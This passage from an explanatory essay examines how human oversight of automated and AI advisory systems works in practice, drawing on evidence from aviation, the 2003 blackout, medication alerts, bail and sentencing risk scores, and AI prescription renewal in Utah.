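Aviation researchers have had longer to study the question. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, were less precise. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. But the study compared different pilots at one point in time, and long-haul pilots fly fewer approaches of any kind, so automation isn't the only possible explanation for the difference.

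*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested the reasoning as well as the hand-flying of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

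A pilot can therefore still fly the aircraft but be poorly prepared to notice that the computer has sent it the wrong way. An advisory-only rule depends more on noticing such errors than on handling the controls. An airline that checked only its pilots' handling could miss a decline in their ability to catch the computer's mistakes.

### Skills that never form

When people lose a skill, a test can show the decline, and retraining can build on what they once knew. People who learned the job with AI may never have developed the skill, so a before-and-after comparison like the Polish one would not detect the gap.

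Suppose a department has 20 doctors who each catch 60 per cent of a system's errors, and two retire each year. Their replacements, trained with the system from the start, each catch 30 per cent. After five years the department's average is 45 per cent, although no doctor has got worse.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI help affects learning. The study asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python programming library that none of them had used. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

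The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the group without AI. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The largest difference was in finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. This is probably because the developers without AI made more errors, a median of three compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them.

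Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39 per cent, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. The study also covered only about an hour's work on one library, Trio, and developers whose jobs depended on it might have paid more attention.

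Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. AI can evidently teach as well as replace practice, but junior staff whose employer wants tasks finished quickly have a strong reason to ask for the solution.

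### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the northeastern US and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). As it developed, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, didn't know that their alarm software had stopped working. The software was purely advisory. It alerted operators when a line or a voltage needed attention, and they decided what to do. The timeline below comes mainly from the task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*.

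| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalled | Nothing, since the alarms just stopped |
| 14:20 to 14:25 | Some remote terminals failed, and the system paged IT staff | Nothing until 14:36, when a technician phoned about one terminal |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line disconnected and reconnected | They had no alarm or log entry, but a neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 |
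| 14:41 | The main alarm server failed, and a backup took over the stalled software | IT staff received a page but did not tell them |
| 14:54 | The backup failed too | Again IT staff did not tell them, though their screens may have slowed badly |
| 15:05 | Another line failed, leaving the grid unable to survive some further losses safely | They did not know the line was out |
| 15:08 | IT staff restarted the main server and thought they had fixed it, but the alarms stayed frozen | IT staff did not ask them whether the alarms worked |
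| Shortly after 16:00 | The blackout began | They had begun to suspect the alarm software only late in the afternoon |

NERC, the North American electric reliability organisation, reports in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm software. They took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was normal. This was an omission error, like those the students made when their aid failed to announce an event. When people outside the control room phoned to report trouble, the operators discounted the calls because their own outdated information showed no problems.

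The operators had the authority to act, and they could have found the problems by going through the computer system's many screens one at a time, because the rest of the system was still collecting valid data. Charts on the control-room wall had gone flat because the computer had stopped updating them, but there is no sign that anyone noticed. Silverstein, an investigator quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, thought that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand in northern Ohio would have kept the failure local. That is about 2.4 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the area that lost power.

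An advisory-only rule would have changed nothing here, because there was no recommendation to reject. Twenty years earlier, Bainbridge had asked who would notice when an alarm system failed. A separate alarm to signal that failure would have helped, but FirstEnergy didn't have one.

The blackout is weaker evidence of skill loss, since nobody tested whether these operators had once been better at running the grid without alarms. It also had other causes, including a regional coordinator's analysis tool that wasn't working properly. But FirstEnergy did not routinely analyse whether its grid could withstand another failure after losing a line or power plant, so its operators had no regular check that would have exposed the danger without an alarm.

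### Keeping a fallback

An organisation has a fallback if it could switch the system off tomorrow and still do its urgent work safely. Staff need regular practice to keep that ability. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. When staff practise during live work, patients or customers may lose whatever benefit the AI brings. Simulation avoids this and can include rare emergencies, but it can't include faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge therefore wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

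Practice needs testing, because people may do it badly. van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a simple measure of change between two unaided tests:

drift = (later score − earlier score) ÷ time between tests

A reviewer who scores 84 per cent one year and 80 per cent the next has a drift of −4 points a year. Di Santi and Florida tried their measures only in a computer simulation. In real tests of 100 cases each, chance alone would often produce a gap of five points, so an employer would need much longer tests or pooled results from many reviewers. Employers also need a fixed standard for new staff, because someone who never had the skill can show a drift of zero.

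Skilled people can't fully replace a failed system if there are too few of them. The employer described earlier had a single reviewer, who went from deciding 40 cases a day by hand to approving 400 with software. If the software fails, that person can decide only 40 cases a day, and the other 360 must wait. The employer needs either enough trained people to call in or a plan for which cases can wait. Without one of these, managers will be reluctant to switch off a system even when they suspect it is faulty.

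A manual fallback isn't always possible. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Where people can take over, the skills worth maintaining are those they need to notice that the system is wrong and to carry on without it. Other skills can lapse. Few people would make accountants practise long division in case their calculators fail. Because a reliable system gives people few chances to practise the skills they would need to take over, Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

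The Senate committee's draft defence act includes a proposal by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton for the Pentagon to assess how AI use affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills", Liang reports. "Maintenance and retention" apply to skills that soldiers already have, so an assessment that followed the wording strictly could overlook recruits who have never planned an operation or read a satellite image without AI.

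The Pentagon would find little long-term research on this. The Polish study covered about three months of AI use and the coding experiment about an hour, and the studies of pilots did not follow the same people over time. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in a random order. Such trials could show whether the drop in detection is real, but a short trial could not show the effects of ten years of reliance. To study those, researchers would have to introduce AI at randomly chosen times in different hospitals or training programmes and test everyone without it each year. They would also need to test whether people can still catch the system's mistakes, which none of these studies of skill measured directly. Waiting will make it harder to find a comparison group that has worked or trained without AI.

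## When people ignore good advice: alerts, judges and distrust of algorithms

Hospital software has warned doctors about risky prescriptions for more than 20 years, and in most studies doctors dismiss the majority of the warnings. American judges also often overrule computer-generated risk scores. Long use of an advisory system therefore doesn't always lead people to obey it.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

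When a doctor enters a prescription electronically, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to the drug, that it interacts with another drug or that the dose is too high. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these decisions and found that doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of alerts.

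An override rate doesn't show whether the doctors were right, so the researchers in many of these studies reviewed patients' records and judged the overrides against medical guidelines. The share they considered appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent.

Doctors who override most alerts may be right or wrong to do so. In one of the reviewed studies, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors treating outpatients overrode 77 per cent of allergy alerts and 78 per cent of alerts about kidney function. The reviewers judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12 per cent of the kidney ones.

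The lowest overall figure, 29.4 per cent, seems to come from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. In that study, 200 of the 300 cases came from the providers who overrode most often, so the share of appropriate overrides may be higher among doctors in general. An override can also be appropriate when the alert is right. One of the most common reasons doctors gave was that they would monitor the patient, which means they accepted that the risk was real. All five studies that looked at harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

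### Why dismissal becomes a habit

Most prescriptions are safe, so even a fairly good alert will usually be wrong when it fires. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 orders are dangerous. An alert that catches 90 of them but also fires on 10 per cent of the safe orders will produce 990 false alarms.

| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alert | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

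Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, about 8 per cent, are right, so a doctor who dismisses every alert without reading it will be correct 11 times out of 12. Each harmless dismissal makes the next one easier. For half the alerts to be right, the software could flag only about 0.9 per cent of safe orders.

Real alerts can be just as unhelpful. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system that generated alerts at a rate of 10.5 per cent across 374,133 medication orders. Of the 382 alerts the study examined, just 28, or 7.3 per cent, were clinically relevant. The study covered 20 drugs chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share among all alerts may have been higher.

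*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports a much heavier load at two Saudi hospitals, where software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Staff overrode 95 per cent of about 4.4 million alerts and recorded no reason for 37.7 per cent. Reviewers who examined a sample found inappropriate overrides most often among drug-allergy alerts, where a mistake can cause anaphylactic shock.

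Dismissing alerts out of habit is understandable but can still be a mistake. In the example, an order with an alert has a 1 in 12 chance of being dangerous, compared with about 1 in 900 for an order without one. Reading all 1,080 alerts at a minute each would take 18 hours, or 12 minutes for each dangerous order found. That is a good use of time if the order could kill someone, but to a busy doctor the alerts feel like a long series of pointless interruptions.

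### Judges and risk scores

US courts use risk assessment tools to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that most of these tools use traditional statistics based on a few factors, such as age and criminal record. The tools are only moderately accurate. Pretrial tools score between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of how well a tool separates people who go on to offend from those who don't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

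In Kentucky, the effect of such a tool faded within a few years. In a 2018 study described by The Intercept (2020), the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points after the state made risk assessments mandatory. The increase was larger for people the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

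Kentucky's bail recommendations may have influenced judges partly by protecting them from blame. Judges already saw risk scores before June 2011, when the state began adding recommendations for cases below a cut-off score (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). Albright found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. This is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision. But some judges followed the recommendations more than others, and Albright also found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

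Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off, who were recommended for an alternative to prison, with those just above it. Judges were 6 percentage points less likely to incarcerate those just below the cut-off, and gave them sentences about 23 per cent shorter. The advice therefore had some influence, but judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of all the offenders recommended for one.

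Overall, the scores did not change how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison, and there was no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. Judges also seemed to use them less over time.

Part of the explanation is that the judges had a different aim. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it actually rose by 4. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young. Whether the judges under-used the tool therefore depends partly on how much a court should care about a defendant's age, which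 a risk score cannot determine.

Some of this discretion was harder to defend. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. *Judging Risk*, which combines sentencing data with a survey of Virginia judges, found that the judges varied greatly in how they used the tool and were divided in their opinions of it.

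### Whether the overrides were any good

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures the quality of overrides by bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Under the law there, judges should consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. A strict judge will see less misconduct simply by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They couldn't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but the courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of more lenient judges.

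On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the study covered only 62 judges, so this group was about six people.

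The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

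### A randomised trial in Dane County

An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, was a stronger test of whether advice improves decisions. In randomly chosen cases, a judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The judge then either required cash bail or released the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The tool also produced recommendations that the judge did not see, which allowed the comparison below.

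| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge chose a signature bond when the tool recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge would have agreed with the tool about 70 per cent of the time without seeing it, so the advice increased agreement by less than 6 percentage points. An auditor who saw only the right-hand column might wrongly conclude that the tool was shaping three-quarters of the decisions. To measure the influence of advice, researchers need to know what people would have decided without it.

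The researchers found no significant difference in the judge's error rate between cases with the advice and cases without it. A decision counted as a mistake if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was arrested again. Nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because the county allocated the advice at random, the share of people who would have misbehaved on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. That share cancels out when the groups are compared, so the researchers could still measure the difference in error rates.

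The tool alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well without it. The judge was therefore sensible to reject much of its advice in this trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model would have done worse than the judge.

An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found some evidence that the advice made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky. It found no substantial effect on racial differences.

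An algorithm beat most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, while another lost to the judge in Dane County. Both results can be right, because a tool can rank defendants well and still give bad advice if its threshold is too strict. The tools and courts differed, and so did the comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County study evaluated the tool's recommendations as given. Those recommendations called for cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, compared with the judge's 25 per cent.

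Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges, with no sign of over-reliance. This is good evidence that people don't inevitably defer to software. But judges have long experience of deciding without a tool, strong views about the purpose of sentencing and, in many places, voters to answer to. A new employee who checks an AI system's work all day may have none of these.

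### Distrust and appreciation

Some people reject algorithms even when they know the algorithm is better. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may under-use advice because they overestimate their own abilities or can't understand how a system works.

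In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers tested a remedy. People were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. Being allowed to make even very small adjustments was enough.

Under an advisory-only rule, the right to change a recommendation may therefore make people more comfortable relying on it, even if they rarely use that right. This is useful when the advice is good, but it could also make people more willing to accept a dangerous system.

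Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite of algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

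The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues mainly showed how people react after watching an algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues' participants generally had not seen the algorithm's results, so they relied on their expectations. The nuclear warning experiment described earlier fits both patterns, since participants followed an AI that had seemed reliable but largely ignored one that had made a single obvious error. Losing trust protected them from a terrible recommendation in that case, but the same reaction to one error by an otherwise excellent adviser would make decisions worse.

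### Combining advice with one's own knowledge

Even someone who neither distrusts nor overrates AI must decide how much weight to give its advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with professional radiologists. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, AI predictions improved the radiologists' average accuracy only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

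Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. The radiologists also treated the two as independent evidence, although both were partly based on the same image.

As an example of the second mistake, suppose a radiologist starts from a 50 per cent chance that a patient has a disease and raises it to 80 per cent after looking at the image. An AI system that relied on exactly the same features also gives 80 per cent. Its prediction adds no information, so the right answer is still 80 per cent. If the radiologist treats the prediction as separate evidence, the estimate rises to 94 per cent (odds of 16:1 instead of 4:1). The same radiologist could therefore be too confident when the AI agrees and too reluctant to change the estimate when it disagrees.

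Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Human with AI against human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
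| The same, when the human was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than the human | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. The shortfall was largest when the AI alone outperformed people alone. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In a bird-identification task with the same design, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

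Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This is plausible but hard to prove from averages, and the results varied widely between experiments. The average effect was a loss of 0.27 for tasks that involved choosing between options and a gain of 0.19 for tasks that involved creating something, such as text, though the gain could have been due to chance. In almost all the experiments, people made the final decision, much as an advisory-only rule requires. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance.

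Most of the experiments predate today's most capable models. If AI is now better than people at more of these tasks, the meta-analysis suggests that human review will more often reduce average accuracy. Even then, a reviewer may be worth keeping to stop rare disasters.

### How one person can do both

People learn to dismiss a system after false alarms and to accept it after a long run of correct advice. In both cases they judge its advice by how reliable it usually is, without looking closely at the case in front of them.

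A doctor using the medication software in the earlier example could learn to dismiss its alerts, because 92 per cent of them are wrong. The same doctor could also learn to assume that an order is safe when no alert appears, because that is true 99.9 per cent of the time. A doctor who did both would let all 100 dangerous orders through, dismissing the alerts on 90 of them and not checking the other ten.

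Something similar may have happened with computer-aided detection in mammography. Radiologists had to dismiss nearly all the software's marks, but in experiments they seemed to be reassured when it marked nothing. A hospital that counted only how often its staff rejected a mark or an alert would conclude that they were judging independently, and would miss their reliance on the software when it flagged nothing.

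People who habitually dismiss advice can also come to accept it too readily. Suppose the developer improves the medication software so that it flags only 0.1 per cent of safe orders and still catches 90 per cent of dangerous ones. About nine alerts in ten would then be right. Doctors would have good reason to start accepting them, but years of dismissing alerts would not have taught them to recognise the one in ten that is still wrong.

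### Why frequent overrides don't prove control

People who often reject a system's advice still control the decisions, both formally and in practice. If they reject everything, they also block every harmful recommendation, including a catastrophic one. But an organisation could get the same protection by switching the system off, without paying for software that nobody uses. Managers who see people ignoring good advice may also decide to automate the decision instead.

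Competent control requires people to reject wrong advice more often than right advice. A doctor who dismisses every alert has a catch rate of 100 per cent, but also a false override rate of 100 per cent. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges had a milder version of this problem. They often overrode the advice, but their overrides made decisions less accurate.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline using an algorithmic tool that, because of a software fault, sometimes showed them the wrong risk score. The fault gave the researchers a rare chance to test whether people reject an algorithm's mistakes. After the tool was introduced, the staff's decisions moved closer to its assessments, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, presumably because they noticed that the score did not fit what they knew about the case.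 This shows that people can come to rely on a system and still resist some of its mistakes when they have other information to check it against, though it doesn't show that the staff caught most of the errors.

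## From advice to obligation to automatic action

An organisation can also take away a person's right to reject advice. Automation creep is a system's step-by-step shift from giving advice to acting, through changes in habit, procedure or law. A full sequence has five stages.

| Stage | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Optional advice | The person | The advice and whatever else the person knows |
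| Advice followed by default | Formally the person, in practice mostly the system | Mostly the advice, unless something looks odd |
| Duty to follow the advice | Whoever wrote the rule, in advance | The system's general record, with the person checking only for permitted exceptions |
| Automatic action with a veto | The system, unless a person steps in | The system's data, plus anything the person notices in time |
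| Automatic action without a veto | The system, within limits its designers set | The system's data alone |

The software can be identical in the first three stages, with only the habits and rules around it changing. All three would therefore be at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer recommends one option. A duty to follow advice gives the decision to people who have accident records and time to study them, but who never see the case at hand. This may or may not be an improvement, depending on how much the person on the spot can add.

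### How airliners avoid each other

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. About once a second it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. It gets their altitude from the replies and their distance from how long the replies take to arrive. It then estimates how soon the aircraft would meet. For example, two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots would meet in 30 seconds.

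TCAS first alerts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

Pilots should respond within about five seconds, usually by climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. At that rate, each aircraft moves about 625 feet in 25 seconds, so together they gain roughly 1,250 feet of separation. If one crew goes the wrong way at the same rate, the two aircraft gain no separation.

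Conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, nearly caused a mid-air collision over Japan on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller meant to tell a Japan Airlines DC-10 to descend but gave the flight number of a Japan Airlines Boeing 747. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The 747's captain dived at the last moment, and the aircraft missed each other by roughly 135 metres. About 100 people on the 747 were injured.

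Seventeen months later, on 1 July 2002, a similar conflict killed 71 people over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Russian Tupolev Tu-154 carrying many schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
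|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerted both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, told the Tupolev again to descend |
| 22 | TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but both planes kept descending. German investigators blamed the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend despite that instruction. They also found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as a backup.

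### A duty to obey, then an autopilot that does

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against it. Controllers must not try to redirect an aircraft that is responding to a TCAS instruction.

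The rule makes sense because each crew's safety depends on what the other does. If each pilot independently went against TCAS 10 per cent of the time, exactly one of the two would do so in 18 per cent of encounters, and the aircraft would tend to move in the same direction. A pilot's judgement would have to be very good to make up for that, but a pilot with 30 seconds and perhaps no view of the other aircraft has little to base that judgement on.

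On some aircraft, the autopilot now flies the TCAS manoeuvre itself, and the pilots can disconnect it at any time. Airbus gained approval for this function on the A380 in 2009 and later offered it on other models. The function prevents slow pilot responses and violent ones, which can injure passengers.

Nobody can say exactly how many lives these changes have saved. Collisions between airliners were already rare, so a low number afterwards proves little by itself. The two encounters are better evidence, because in both of them the TCAS instructions would have moved the aircraft apart, and going against them brought the aircraft closer together. Engineers can also simulate recorded encounters to compare the outcomes when pilots follow the instructions and when they don't.

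Requiring pilots to obey TCAS doesn't help when it gives no instruction. In 2006 a business jet collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the airliner. The jet's transponder was not transmitting, and TCAS gave neither crew a warning.

Engineers have also fixed TCAS in response to failures. It was supposed to reverse its instructions if one aircraft went the wrong way, but it did not do so at Überlingen. A later version corrected this, and Europe made that version compulsory.

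### When the pilot can't respond

The case for automatic action is strongest when the person is unconscious. Fighter pilots can become disoriented or fixate on a target, and they can also pass out during hard turns. An unconscious pilot cannot catch errors or respond to a spoken warning to pull up.

In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The system compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. The designers set it to act only at almost the last moment, because pilots who fly low on purpose would soon switch off a system that kept interfering.

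By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016 a student passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled his jet out of a supersonic dive as his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. A cockpit video made the case well known.

This evidence is more direct than that for TCAS, because investigators can be fairly sure what would have happened to a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot. But the system acts for a few seconds in a situation where almost no pilot would want to do anything else, so the evidence doesn't show that pilots in general should have less control.

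### Google's data centres

In other cases, organisations have removed people's discretion mainly because it was slow or expensive. In 2016, Google's AI company DeepMind reported that its system for recommending data-centre cooling settings could cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out, but they found this took too much effort. By 2018, Google had therefore given the system direct control at several data centres.

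Every five minutes the AI read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible settings and chose those that would use the least energy within safety limits. A separate local control system checked each instruction against the operators' own limits before carrying it out. The AI also discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. Savings were 12 per cent when direct control began and grew as the AI collected more data.

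The figures are Google's own, but the arrangement seems sound. A bad setting usually shows up as a rising temperature within minutes, while there is still time to correct it. The system also went from optional advice to automatic action with no stage in between when following the advice was required.

### Prescription renewal in Utah

Utah is moving more gradually. The state has waived some licensing rules so that Doctronic, a health technology company, can use an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The chatbot can't start a new treatment, change a dose or prescribe controlled substances. Officials hoped to lower costs, reduce missed medication and relieve clinicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. People who run out of medicine can become seriously ill, so the motive is more than convenience.

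In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the next phase, the system can send renewals directly, and the company plans to check 10 per cent of cases. The state originally required a total of 250 prescriptions before the pilot could move to that phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it now requires 250 within each group of drugs, as well as the office's approval. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that a doctor still had to approve every renewal in October 2026. The office lists the pilot's first term as ending that month, and any extension needs a new decision. In November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the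 programme but dropped two drugs.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the state's published results for the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and escalated 28 to a physician. Physicians wanted more information in 9 per cent of the recommended renewals, or about six of the 72. They thought 31 per cent of the escalations were too cautious, or about nine of the 28. A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and approved most of them, so at least one physician approved 97 per cent of the recommendations.

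Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The agreement is encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might have seen no reason to object. The state has commissioned an independent review.

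Using agreement to decide when to reduce review also has the weakness that reviewers who approve too easily make the system look ready for less review. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that another Utah pilot, run by Legion Health for psychiatric drugs, requires more than 98 per cent agreement over 250 requests and then 99 per cent over 1,000. Careless reviewing would make it easier for the company to meet those thresholds.

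Even with perfect reviewers, reviewing 250 cases can't rule out rare mistakes. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously wrong, reviewers would have a 78 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 250. If physicians then reviewed 10 per cent of renewals, they would see about one such mistake for every 10,000 renewals issued, possibly after the patient had taken the drug.

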